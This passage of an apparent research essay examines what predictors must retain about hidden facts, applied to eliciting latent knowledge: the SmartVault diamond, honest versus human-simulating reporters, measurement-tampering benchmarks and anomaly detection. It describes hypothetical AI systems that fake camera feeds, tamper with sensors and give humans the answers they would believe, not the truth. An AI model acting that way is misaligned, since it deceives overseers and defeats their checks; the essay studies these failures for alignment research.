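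During training, the networks' states gained information about the variables that matter for reward and lost some, but never all, of their information about the wandering ones. With four wandering variables in the corridor task, the state still held more information about them than about the agent's situation, because there was much more to know about them. The amounts kept changing long after the agent had reached the highest possible reward, so training removes irrelevant information slowly.

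Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the information by training another network to find as much of it as possible. This gives a lower bound, so the estimate can also fall because the information has become harder to find.

A more important limit on what this experiment shows about prediction is that its networks learned to estimate reward. A network that predicts all its observations would need the wandering variables, because the next reading depends on where each variable is now. After many steps, the best estimate of a variable's position is 0.62 times the latest reading plus 0.38 times the previous estimate. A predictor that used only the latest reading would lose about 0.1 bits per step for each variable, and one that ignored the readings would lose more and more as the variable wandered off. A variable would be irrelevant to a predictor only if its readings stopped for good and it affected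 nothing else afterwards.

### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler predicted the orbits of the planets from geometric patterns alone, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. The network predicted the positions of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen before. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of solar systems.

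Did the network need force to predict the orbits? It did need to determine acceleration, at least implicitly. The simulation leaves out the pull of the planets on each other, so a planet's acceleration depends on where it is relative to the sun and on the sun's mass. One can calculate it approximately from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)².

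An accurate predictor outputs the next position, so its predictions and the recent positions determine the acceleration. But accurate prediction does not guarantee that the network represents the acceleration in a form it could learn to output from a few training examples.

Force is acceleration times the planet's mass, and the orbits reveal much less about the mass. A light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same path forever, with only the sun's slight motion to distinguish them. The mass is a hidden fact much like the diamond, and a network given only positions can't be expected to infer it. This can't explain the whole failure, because the wrong mass would only make all the forces on a planet too large or too small by the same factor, whereas Vafa and colleagues found laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's.

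Small errors in position may explain more of it. If the data contain 100 positions per circular orbit, the formula's numerator is only about 0.4% of the orbit's radius. An error of 0.1% of the radius in the next position therefore causes an error of about 25% in the acceleration. A network can predict positions very well even when the accelerations calculated from its predictions are inaccurate. The audits in the vault had a similar problem, since dividing by a small probability magnified every error.

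Ptolemy's model of the solar system accurately predicted observations from Earth but got a hidden variable, the Moon's distance, wrong. It implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test for problems in which every sequence leads to a known state, such as a board position in Othello. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled sequences, and record its outputs for other sequences. They repeat this with many sets of random labels. If the network groups sequences by state, two sequences that end in the same state should always get the same output, and two that end in different states should often get different outputs.

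For Othello, the networks' outputs depended on the set of legal next moves rather than the complete board. Two boards can allow the same next moves but different moves later on, so an ideal predictor of the whole game would have to distinguish them. The test only measures how a network generalises from a few examples, so the network's activations may still encode the complete board. Networks that did better on the test also learned new tasks better when those tasks depended on the underlying state.

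### Why a transformer can keep what a minimal predictor drops

In the theorems about optimal predictors, a predictor's state is everything it carries forward. A recurrent network's state is one list of numbers. A transformer keeps activations for every token in its context window (the stretch of text it can process at once), and attention lets each new position read from all the earlier ones. After an alarm and a hundred frames with a diamond, the activations for the alarm token are still there. As long as the whole past fits in the window, the transformer's full state contains it, including everything a minimal predictor would have discarded.

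However, a transformer doesn't need to hold a sufficient summary of the sequence at every position. Suppose a sequence starts with a 0 or a 1, continues with 50 random letters and ends with a copy of the first digit. The transformer can leave the digit at the first position and look it up when it predicts the copy. Probes at the first 49 letters might then fail to detect the digit, even though the network predicts the copy perfectly.

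*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves more generally that, for some processes, a next-token predictor can be optimal even though the activations that feed its output layer are not sufficient for predicting the whole future. Training a network to predict several tokens at once does not remove the problem. Teoh and colleagues give the same explanation: attention can look up old tokens when needed, so nothing pushes the network to compress the past into a summary at every step.

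Teoh and colleagues propose an extra training objective to supply that pressure. It trains the network to make its last-layer activations at each position predictable from the activations at the previous position and the new token. They prove that if a network meets this objective perfectly and also predicts every next token optimally, its activations at each position are sufficient to predict the rest of the sequence optimally. The current activations give the probabilities of the next token. Together with that token, they also give the next activations, which give the probabilities of the token after that, and so on.

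This sets a minimum for the information that activations keep at every position, but still no maximum. Activations that recorded the alarm forever would also meet the objective, because the record at one position predicts the record at the next.

The result of probing a transformer thus depends on which position's activations are probed. In the experiment with the bell curves, the activations at the tenth number revealed little about the first nine, but each of those nine presumably remained readable at its own position. Finding the alarm in the activations at the alarm token would also be unsurprising, since the alarm is in the input. Finding it at later positions, or finding that the network had calculated something from it, would be more interesting.

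### An experiment that still seems to be missing

No published experiment seems to have trained a network on next-token prediction with a hidden fact that earlier tokens reveal but later tokens never depend on. The early numbers in the bell-curve experiment come close, but they are observed, not hidden. The vault could provide a more direct test.

Each training sequence would start with the alarm reading and continue with, say, 200 frames. To give the network something to learn, each frame could also show a digit from the Zero-One-Random process. Some networks would train on sequences without audits. Others would train on data in which an auditor reports at a random time whether the diamond is there, in every sequence, one in ten or one in a thousand. Remembering the alarm would help these networks predict the auditor's report, so probing them would show what a probe finds when the information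 is needed.

The experimenters would then fit probes 1, 10 and 100 frames after the first frame, using only sequences that show a diamond. In these sequences, the correct probability that the diamond is there is either 50%, after an alarm, or 99.4%, after silence, so a probe for this probability is equivalent to a probe for whether the alarm sounded. Success on networks trained without audits would show that they retain information about the alarm, but not that they represent anything about the diamond, because the prank world would have produced the same training data.

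Recurrent networks would give the clearest result, because the memory of the alarm would have to survive every update of a single state. With transformers, a comparison with untrained networks is essential, because an attention layer that weights all earlier tokens equally passes a small share of the alarm on to every later position. After 100 tokens the share is about 1%, which a probe might still be able to read.

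Training should continue well after the loss stops falling, because the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues were still losing irrelevant information long after their performance peaked. It would also help to vary network size and the penalty on large weights. A wide network with no penalty might well keep the alarm for a long time. In a narrow network, the alarm takes up space that could hold information that lowers the loss.

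If a probe finds a record of the alarm in a network, the experimenters could replace it with the record from a silent episode, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with beliefs about agents. In a network that trained with audits, the predicted chance that an audit finds the diamond should rise from 50% to 99.4%. In a network that trained without them, the predictions should hardly change. The experimenters could then train this second network on a few hundred audited sequences. If it learned to use the alarm much faster than a network that had not kept a record of the alarm, the stored information would have been useful.

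A harder version would replace the alarm token with two early symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the alarm would sound only when they differ. Neither symbol alone gives any information about the alarm, and a linear probe can't recover the alarm from the two stored symbols. If a linear probe could still read the alarm from trained networks but not from untrained ones, the trained networks would have computed this fact about the vault even though doing so barely reduced their loss.

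## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the example of the vault with a camera and a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked how to train a model to report facts that its internal state contains but its predictions don't show, a problem now usually called ELK. The theorems about prediction matter here because a reporter, which is trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, cannot report a fact that this state doesn't contain.

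### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the building could take, and forecasts what the cameras would show next. People rate these forecasts, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage would be rated highly. Many of the candidate plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. People might give high ratings both to the footage from a plan that stops a thief and to the footage from one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the thief walks out.

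Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't supply correct answers for plans they don't understand, so they train the reporter on easy cases, such as those where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious, hoping it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

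This training could produce at least two reporters. The direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's representation of the situation. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for instance, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

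In the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person, and the training data contain no labels for those cases. If people occasionally mislabel an easy case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### When does a model know something?

ELK asks for a model's knowledge, so a lot depends on what counts as knowing. An appendix to the ELK report lists seven informal signs. Three of them concern the question: it must be about something definite in the world, the competing answers must be clearly different, and the model must understand the words. The other four tie knowledge to prediction:

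- the fact has observable effects, which people roughly understand;
- the fact matters to the loss, so that different outputs would be best if the fact were different;
- some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and the model's loss is lower because of it;
- on the input in question, the model's output scores much better than it would have if the fact had been otherwise.

In an online discussion of the report, Christiano said more briefly that a model knows X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss.

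Without audits, after an alarm and one frame, every later frame will show a diamond whether or not the real one is there. The real diamond's whereabouts therefore don't affect how any output scores, so by Christiano's test, the predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is there. This is true even if the predictor still has a perfect record of the alarm, because the record no longer changes its behavior. By the same test, the predictor that counts 1s knows only whether its count is zero.

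The definition therefore excludes facts that an optimal predictor may ignore. In this situation, even a complete solution to ELK could leave the operators uninformed about the diamond, because the model would have no latent knowledge of it to elicit.

The boundary isn't sharp. If audits are possible but rare, an optimal predictor behaves differently after an alarm, though it gains very little from this. Christiano's short version counts this as knowledge, but the longer list requires a large difference in loss on the particular input, which exists only in the rare episodes with an audit. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that their signs are necessary for knowledge, and Christiano has called this the main respect in which ELK is not well defined. He also warned that arguments for the impossibility of ELK tend to rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows. The vault after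 the first frame is such a case, so it doesn't prove that ELK can't be solved.

### Four kinds of vault question

An honest reporter should answer a question differently depending on where the answer could come from. In the examples below, the predictor has just processed an alarm and a frame showing the diamond, and nobody will ever inspect the vault.

| Where the answer comes from | Example | Honest answer |
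|---|---|---|
| prediction forces the state to contain it | Will the feed go on showing a diamond? | "Yes." |
| the past contains it, but the predictor may forget it | Did the alarm sound? | "Yes", if the state still records it. Otherwise "I have no record; it does in 9.5% of such cases." |
| only assumptions from outside the data fix it | Is the diamond there? | "50% if whoever fakes the feed takes the diamond, 100% if they leave it." |
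| nothing observed bears on it | Does the coin under the pedestal show heads? | "I have no evidence about that." |

The first kind covers only facts about future observations, which prediction forces the state to contain. Facts about the room follow from these only with an extra assumption. For example, when the feed shows an empty vault, we can infer that the diamond is gone if we assume that nobody fakes an empty vault.

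A simple partial remedy for forgettable facts is to save the observations that reveal them. Because the alarm reading was an observation, the operators can save it and give it to the reporter along with the predictor's state. A comment on *Some hacky ELK ideas* similarly notes that the readings after tampering can be identical to normal ones, even though earlier readings led the predictor to expect the tampering. A saved log helps less when the evidence is spread over thousands of frames. The reporter would then have to infer something the predictor may never have inferred, but the goal of ELK is a reporter that adds little computation to what the predictor already does.

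For the third kind, a single number would be misleading. An answer of "75%" mixes the theft world and the prank world in a proportion that no footage supports. The operators can use the conditional answer, because they may well know more about thieves than the feed shows. To find out about the coin, they would have to look under the pedestal.

### Predicting a fake without following the diamond

The vault may seem too simple to be a fair comparison, because its predictor only has to continue a feed. The SmartVault's predictor has to forecast footage for a huge variety of plans, most of them new to it. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without knowing about the tampering. To predict the footage accurately across many plans, it would seem to need a good model of screens, thieves and rooms.

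A small example shows what this argument does and doesn't establish. Suppose a plan either puts up a screen or doesn't, and then either lets a thief in or locks the door. The screen shows a flawless picture of the diamond forever.

| Plan | Footage | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| no screen, door locked | diamond | there |
| no screen, thief | empty pedestal | gone |
| screen, door locked | diamond | there |
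| screen, thief | diamond | gone |

Three of these plans lead to the same footage, so a minimal summary of the plan doesn't distinguish them and needn't record the screen or the theft. But the predictor has to compute that summary from the plan. In the last plan, the footage shows a diamond only because of the screen, so a predictor that works out its forecast from what the plan does must establish at some point that the screen goes up. (It could avoid this by memorising every plan, which is feasible for four plans but not for millions.) The predictor doesn't have to establish that the thief gets the diamond, because the thief doesn't affect the footage once the screen is up.

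So the reply is convincing about tampering but much weaker about the diamond. It also depends on practical limits on a predictor's size rather than on the theorems about sufficiency.

*Is ELK enough?* describes a predictor that takes this shortcut. When every sensor permanently feeds it a simulation of a quiet vault, the predictor stops tracking the real diamond and reuses the same internal variable for the simulated one. A direct translator reads that variable and answers that the diamond is in the vault, whatever has happened to the real one. The essay points out that the predictor must still represent the fact that it has entered the simulation, because otherwise the shortcut could make its forecasts wrong. The operators should therefore ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors.

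Even that question can fail. In the essay's second example, the plan builds another AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what this AI will do, but it can foresee that the footage will look normal, much as a weak chess player can't predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but can predict that he will win. The predictor might then never work out whether the new AI tampers with the sensors, so the operators would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with them. The essay raises the concern that there may be many more such cases, each requiring a question less directly about the diamond.

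One commenter replied that an AI can't use information it doesn't have, for instance to turn on its operators. This somewhat reduces the worry about scheming, but the diamond can still be stolen. A search procedure that ranks plans by their predicted footage ranks the two plans with a screen equally, so it can pick the one with the thief even if no part of the system has computed that the diamond will disappear. The commenter would prefer that the predictor, planner and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter has access to whatever made the planner choose the plan.

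The operators may not need to know where the diamond is, though. Christiano and colleagues most want to know whether good-looking footage has its ordinary cause, a working camera pointed at an undisturbed room. An operator who rejects every plan that would give the footage a different cause will reject some harmless plans, such as the one with a screen and a locked door, but will also avoid the theft.

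Another possibility is to simulate unobserved events using the dynamics the predictor has learned. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* suggests this, while accepting that an efficient predictor may not compute what happens behind a screen on its own. If the model has learned how thieves carry diamonds in full view, it may give a sensible answer about a thief behind the screen. This assumes that things behind screens behave like things in front of them. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the predictor's training on permanently screened rooms provides no evidence for it.

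### Fakes that can fail

Most real fakes aren't perfect or permanent. The ELK report mentions a screen that later rips, after which the footage shows an empty pedestal if the thief came and a diamond if the door was locked. An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two plans from the beginning. As with audits, training rewards this distinction only weakly if screens seldom rip.

Suppose instead that the picture is flawed because it lacks a tiny scratch that is visible on the real diamond in the early frames. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* observes that the early scratch is then no evidence about the later frames, which indicates that the two apparent diamonds are different things in the predictor's model. To forecast the later frames correctly, the predictor has to represent that they show the picture. But the picture looks the same with or without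 a thief behind it, so correct forecasts still don't require the predictor to represent the theft.

Predicting the results of inspections requires knowing about the diamond only if those results depend on what is actually in the room. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in the room with replicas and imitates the result of any experiment. If somebody cracked an egg, the machines would produce the sound and the yolk. In a less exotic case, an AI could find new sensors and tamper with those too, or propose an "inspection" that is itself the tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to handle cases where no further action reveals that anything is wrong. In such cases, even the strong form of optimal prediction, which covers all future actions, doesn't guarantee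 that the predictor retains the facts about the room.

A fake that never leaves any trace is probably rare. But for a trained network, a trace that appears once in a million episodes is hardly different from no trace, so the perfect fake is more useful for understanding what networks may ignore than such a strange case might seem.

### Does the predictor need a concept of a diamond?

According to one forum argument, ELK implicitly assumes that the predictor and people share a concept. The problem allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but it also assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond and that this knowledge is useful to it. If so, "diamond" must be a natural category for both the predictor and people, and useful to both for roughly the same reasons. Otherwise nothing in the predictor would make the direct translator a more natural reporter than the human simulator, and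 ELK would be unsolvable.

The argument includes the caveat that the two may not need to use the concept for the same reasons. You could follow a footballer's location with a tracking device, which works because he moves continuously, or by reading about his club's fixtures online. Both methods track the same man, though they rely on different facts about him.

A direct translator can also work when the predictor lacks a human concept. A predictor that stores the contents of every point in space has no variable for the diamond, yet its state determines where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which people believe that flu comes from miasma and the AI models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people call miasma.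 If somebody had poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. The researchers consider this case borderline and wouldn't count a failure on it against a proposed solution.

Translation requires the predictor's state to determine the answer, or at least its probability. This is a weaker condition than a shared concept, and the perfect fake shows that it can fail even when the concept is shared. The predictor in *Is ELK enough?* has a variable for a diamond, but after the sensors switch to the simulation, that variable refers to the wrong diamond.

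The forum argument is more persuasive about learning. If the map from the predictor's state to "the diamond is there" is long and unnatural, training on a limited set of labels may well learn a simpler one. The theorem on natural latents doesn't help here, because in the theft world the variable it guarantees is what the feed shows.

### What labelled cases add

When a person opens the vault and records whether the diamond is there, the label comes from checking the vault directly. Human labels like this can supply the map from the predictor's state to the hidden fact, which footage alone can't.

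Human labels determine the reporter's answers only for the kinds of cases that people label. Suppose the predictor's state contains the probabilities of the vault's three hidden states, and the reporter multiplies them by three weights and adds up the results. People label only nights on which the camera feed is certainly genuine. The labels from nights with a diamond set the first weight to 1, and those from nights without one set the second to 0. The third weight, for a fake feed, can take any value and still fit every label. The reporter is right in the theft world if that weight is 0, but if it is 1, the reporter gives the answer that a person who trusted the feed would give.

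Training will still give the third weight some value. If it keeps all weights as small as possible, that value is 0, and the reporter is honest in the theft world. Now suppose the predictor stores the same information as two other numbers, the probability that the feed shows a diamond and the probability that the feed is fake. The labels set the first weight to 1, keeping the weights small sets the second to 0, and the reporter reports that the diamond is there whenever the feed shows it. The labels and the information are the same as before, but the different encoding has reversed the reporter's answer.

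More varied labels would help. In one of the ELK report's strategies, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what happened, which supplies labels for some fake feeds. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 misses it, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws gets it right. But it may still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows, which a direct translator would report if the predictor had predicted it. Labels for each kind of tampering that people can stage determine one more weight, but the weights for unfamiliar kinds stay undetermined.

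Other strategies try to favor the direct translator by some property besides its answers, such as simplicity. Simplicity favors the translator only if the dictionary it needs is smaller than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator has to contain. The dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator may be the simpler of the two.

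In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas on eliciting latent knowledge and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that starts from two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose any story that fits the footage. The post adds that when tampering is plausible, observations necessarily leave many facts undetermined, including whether any tampering occurred.

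None of this makes it unlikely that a reporter will answer honestly in cases people can't check. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that translating the predictor's knowledge into answers is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. But expecting honesty to carry over from checkable cases to uncheckable ones relies on an assumption about how training generalises, and a predictor's accuracy on footage is not evidence for that assumption.

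### Stolen diamonds in Python

Researchers can test this step in a setting where they secretly know the answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for such tests. The one most like the vault example consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a list containing a Diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three print statements report whether the list contains anything as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains anything as hard, and whether its text description includes the word "Diamond". A model learns to predict the three results.

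In a typical fake, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and other lines make the list always show the right shine and description. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

The data have two parts. In the trusted part, the checks always agree with the truth, as in cases that people understand. In the untrusted part, they sometimes don't, and the method under test is given no information about where they disagree. The task is to turn the model into a detector of the real diamond. The detector is scored on programs that pass all three checks. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen program with the diamond present above one with the diamond gone. A detector that learned only "all three checks pass" would rank these programs equally and score 50%.

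The proportions in the untrusted training data determine how much information about the diamond a model must keep to predict the checks. In 40% of the programs all checks pass and the diamond is there, and in 10% all checks pass and it is gone. If at least one check fails, the diamond is almost always gone. A model that kept only the three check outcomes would therefore be uncertain about the diamond in half of all programs, by 0.72 bits each, or 0.36 bits averaged over all programs. The total uncertainty about the diamond is 0.97 bits, and the program's text resolves all of it. Even a perfect predictor of the checks could therefore discard about 37% of the information about the diamond.

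In practice, the model has to step through the code to predict the checks, and the code stays in its context window. In 2023, Roger and colleagues reported that the task is easy for a model trained on the true labels, so the information is at least accessible. Without those labels, their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach maximum performance. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data by hand instead of training an AI to tamper.

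In a second dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. Sometimes the AI fakes a bank's website instead. The measurements are GPT-4's guesses about what an auditor in the story would find. The trusted stories are simpler than the untrusted ones. Many untrusted stories include hacking or forgery unrelated to the audit, so a detector that only reacts to suspicious behavior would do badly.

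Later work, such as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), has moved towards language models that may hold back what they know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the direct translator and the human simulator, and proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is. After training on a range of evaluators, the model receives a description of an ideal one, in the hope that it will answer as if someone could check everything. This makes the extrapolation explicit but still relies on it, because the ideal evaluator lies outside the training range and a human simulator with adjustable skill could also fit every evaluator within it.

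### Looking for the normal reason

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had turned to a less demanding question. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. The first step is to explain, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, why it forecasts a diamond in these cases. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The next step is to check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan whose predicted footage shows a diamond. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the footage is unchanged but the explanation fails, because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable.

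This approach doesn't require a map from the predictor's state to the diamond's location. It would flag a fake feed in both the theft world and the prank world, which is useful to an operator who can reject the plan. It still needs trusted cases, in which the feed ordinarily shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. It also needs a precise account of what an explanation is and a way to find one for a large network. The Alignment Research Center had neither at the time, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

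The method can detect tampering only if the tampering changes how the predictor arrives at its forecast. It should do so in the plan with a screen and a thief, because the screen makes the predicted footage show a diamond. In the original vault, once the first frame has arrived, a minimal predictor forecasts a diamond by the same steps whether or not the alarm went off, so the method has no unusual reason for the forecast to detect. The check would have to run one step earlier, while the alarm reading still affects the forecast.

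## What probes of language models can show about belief

A language model is trained mostly on text by people who wrote down what they believed, whereas the vault's predictor was trained on camera footage. Predicting that text requires information about the writers' beliefs, and requires information about the truth only where the truth affects what they wrote. A probe that seems to detect truth in a model's activations may therefore be detecting common opinion.

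### What predicting text requires

Many people believe that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds, although goldfish can remember things for months. Suppose that 80% of the people who write about goldfish memory believe the myth. Believers complete the sentence "A goldfish's memory lasts" with "three seconds" nine times in ten, and other writers do so one time in ten, as a joke. An optimal predictor then gives "three seconds" a probability of

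0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Suppose the writer has just cited a journal of animal behavior, as 30% of informed writers do but only 1% of believers. The probability that this writer believes the myth drops from 80% to about 12%, and the probability of "three seconds" drops to 19%.

The predictor's state must determine how likely the writer is to believe the myth, because we can calculate that probability by subtracting 0.1 from the predicted probability of "three seconds" and dividing the result by 0.8. But these numbers would be the same if goldfish really did forget everything after three seconds and people's opinions were unchanged, because the two worlds would produce the same text, just as the theft world and the prank world produce the same feed.

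More generally, let B be what the writers believe about a question, and suppose the truth, Z, affects the text only through B. Then

P(text) = Σ P(B) P(text | B),

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs and Z does not appear. To infer Z from B, one also needs P(Z | B), which describes how reliable the writers are on this question. A model might learn from other topics how reliable different kinds of writers tend to be. Applying this to goldfish requires an assumption that text about goldfish can't test.

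Text doesn't always reveal what its writer believes. If a sincere writer and a satirist who never breaks character produce the same sentences, a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, point out that a model trained on truthful writers can still make false statements, because truthful people repeat falsehoods they believe.

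The truth can affect text even when it doesn't change people's opinions on the question. A fishkeeper who believes the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory may still write in her diary that her goldfish gather at the surface when she rings a bell at feeding time. If goldfish really forgot everything within seconds, such reports would be rarer, so text from that world would differ from ours. An optimal predictor must match how often these reports occur, but it needn't connect them with the claim about three-second memory unless the connection helps it predict something, such as an argument in which somebody cites the bell as evidence against the myth.

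The truth has its clearest effect on text where something other than opinion determines the next words. For example, a program's output depends on what the code does, whatever the programmer expected, and a table of football results doesn't depend on last week's forecasts.

### Extracting entailment from an ideal language model

A perfect predictor of text may have to capture relations between sentences even when it has no information about which sentences are true. Merrill and colleagues proved this for entailment, where a sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true whenever x is. The hidden variable in their model is the writer's belief state w, a full description of what the writer believes, and the corpus contains text by writers with many different belief states.

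In the simplest version, each writer repeatedly picks at random among the n(w) options that are true in w, one of which is to stop writing. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

meaning that a writer who has just written x is as likely to continue with y as to repeat x. To see why, take every belief state in which x is true and y is false, and add up P(w)/n(w)². The sum is the difference p(xx) − p(xy). All its terms are positive, so it can be zero only if no such belief state exists.

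Suppose writers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two cats. They can write "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" or "John has at least two cats", or they can stop. They write only what they believe and choose among their options with equal probability. A writer who believes John has two cats has three options, and the others have two each. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27, the same as the probability of "at least two" twice, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The probability of "at least one" twice is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9), or about 0.120, but the probability of "at least one" followed by "at least two" is only about 0.037, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

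Real people don't pick true sentences at random. A more realistic version follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that speakers try to be informative without saying too much. A "Gricean" writer produces a text with probability proportional to

exp(α × information the text gives a reader − cost of the text),

where the cost could be the text's length and α sets how much the writer cares about being informative. For these writers, the test for entailment becomes

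p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. If x entails y, a reader who has seen x learns nothing more from y. The odds of writing y instead of stopping then depend only on the cost of y. The same is true after y itself, so the two ratios are equal.

The converse has an exception. The equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, according to an erratum to the original proof cited in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

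The theorem assumes exact probabilities, and estimating them by counting sentences takes a huge amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculated that doing this for four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, so ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had.

A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also requires an accurate probability for y followed by y. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so an error in that probability hardly affects the training loss. As with the rare audits of the vault, a model that predicts very well may still not reveal something that exact prediction would. However, in a small artificial language with three belief states, simple models trained on simulated Gricean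 writers made it possible to detect entailment better than chance.

Merrill and colleagues also proved a general result that doesn't depend on Grice. Text probabilities determine a relation between meanings if and only if, whenever two assignments of meaning disagree about the relation, they give different probabilities to at least one text. Entailment plausibly meets this condition, because what sentences mean affects how people combine them. But a predictor could capture that "goldfish remember for months" entails "goldfish remember for longer than three seconds" without any information about whether either sentence is true.

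### A relation that appeared in reverse

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took logarithms to get the score

log p(xy) − log p(x, end) − log p(yy) + log p(y, end),

which should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with higher scores for the pairs in which x entails y. Models that were better at predicting text generally gave better results with the reversed test. For sentences built around "and" and "or", however, the original direction worked better.

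The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the sixth followed from the first five. It did in about 2 to 19 cases per thousand, depending on the source. By a conservative estimate, a Gricean writer would write such a sentence at most once in about 22,000. Of the redundant sentences, 44% repeated an earlier statement and 36% gave a summary or conclusion. For example, one reviewer described watery oysters in detail and then added that they were disappointing.

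Repeating x several times before y did not restore the predicted direction, as it should have if people repeated themselves only to guard against readers missing something. Merrill and colleagues suggest instead that writers are more likely to include a conclusion after its explanation because it is easier to process there. This could reverse the test's direction, but it doesn't explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

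The predictions therefore contained information about entailment, but the theory gave the wrong rule for extracting it. The researchers could discover this only because they had sentence pairs with known answers.

### What a successful probe establishes

A probe learns from labels how to read a model's internal states. Suppose an experimenter labels 1,000 statements as true or false, and most people are right about 950 of them. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement will score 95%, although it is wrong about the other 50, which are common misconceptions. Testing it separately on those 50 would reveal these errors. But a probe that detects what encyclopedias contain would probably pass even this test, since the experimenter's labels are likely to come from the same kind of source.

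A probe might fit labels other than "true" and "false" just as well. To predict medieval medical texts, a model needs information about what physicians believed at the time. If an experimenter labeled statements by whether a medieval physician would have accepted them, a probe might fit those labels very accurately, but hardly anyone would conclude that the model believes that bloodletting works. The probe's success would be evidence that the activations contain the labeled information, but not that the model uses it or takes it to be true.

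Intervening on the activations can establish that a model uses a representation. In the goldfish example, lowering the represented probability that the writer believes the myth from 80% to 10% should lower the prediction of "three seconds" from 74% to 18%. If it does, the model uses a representation of the writer's opinion. This would not be evidence that the model represents how long goldfish actually remember things.

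The experimenter could separate the two by looking at how the same change affects the fishkeeper's diary. A change in the writer's opinion should affect what she asserts about goldfish memory but not whether her fish come to the bell, whereas a change in the represented fact should affect both. This test works only for facts that leave evidence other than people's opinions.

Adding a direction to a model's activations tests something different from removing one. If adding the direction changes the output, the model can respond to it, but may not normally rely on it. If removing the direction makes the model perform worse, that is evidence that the model does normally rely on it. A removal that has no effect is inconclusive, because the model could have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

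### Early attempts to find truth in activations

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. Their method searched the activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

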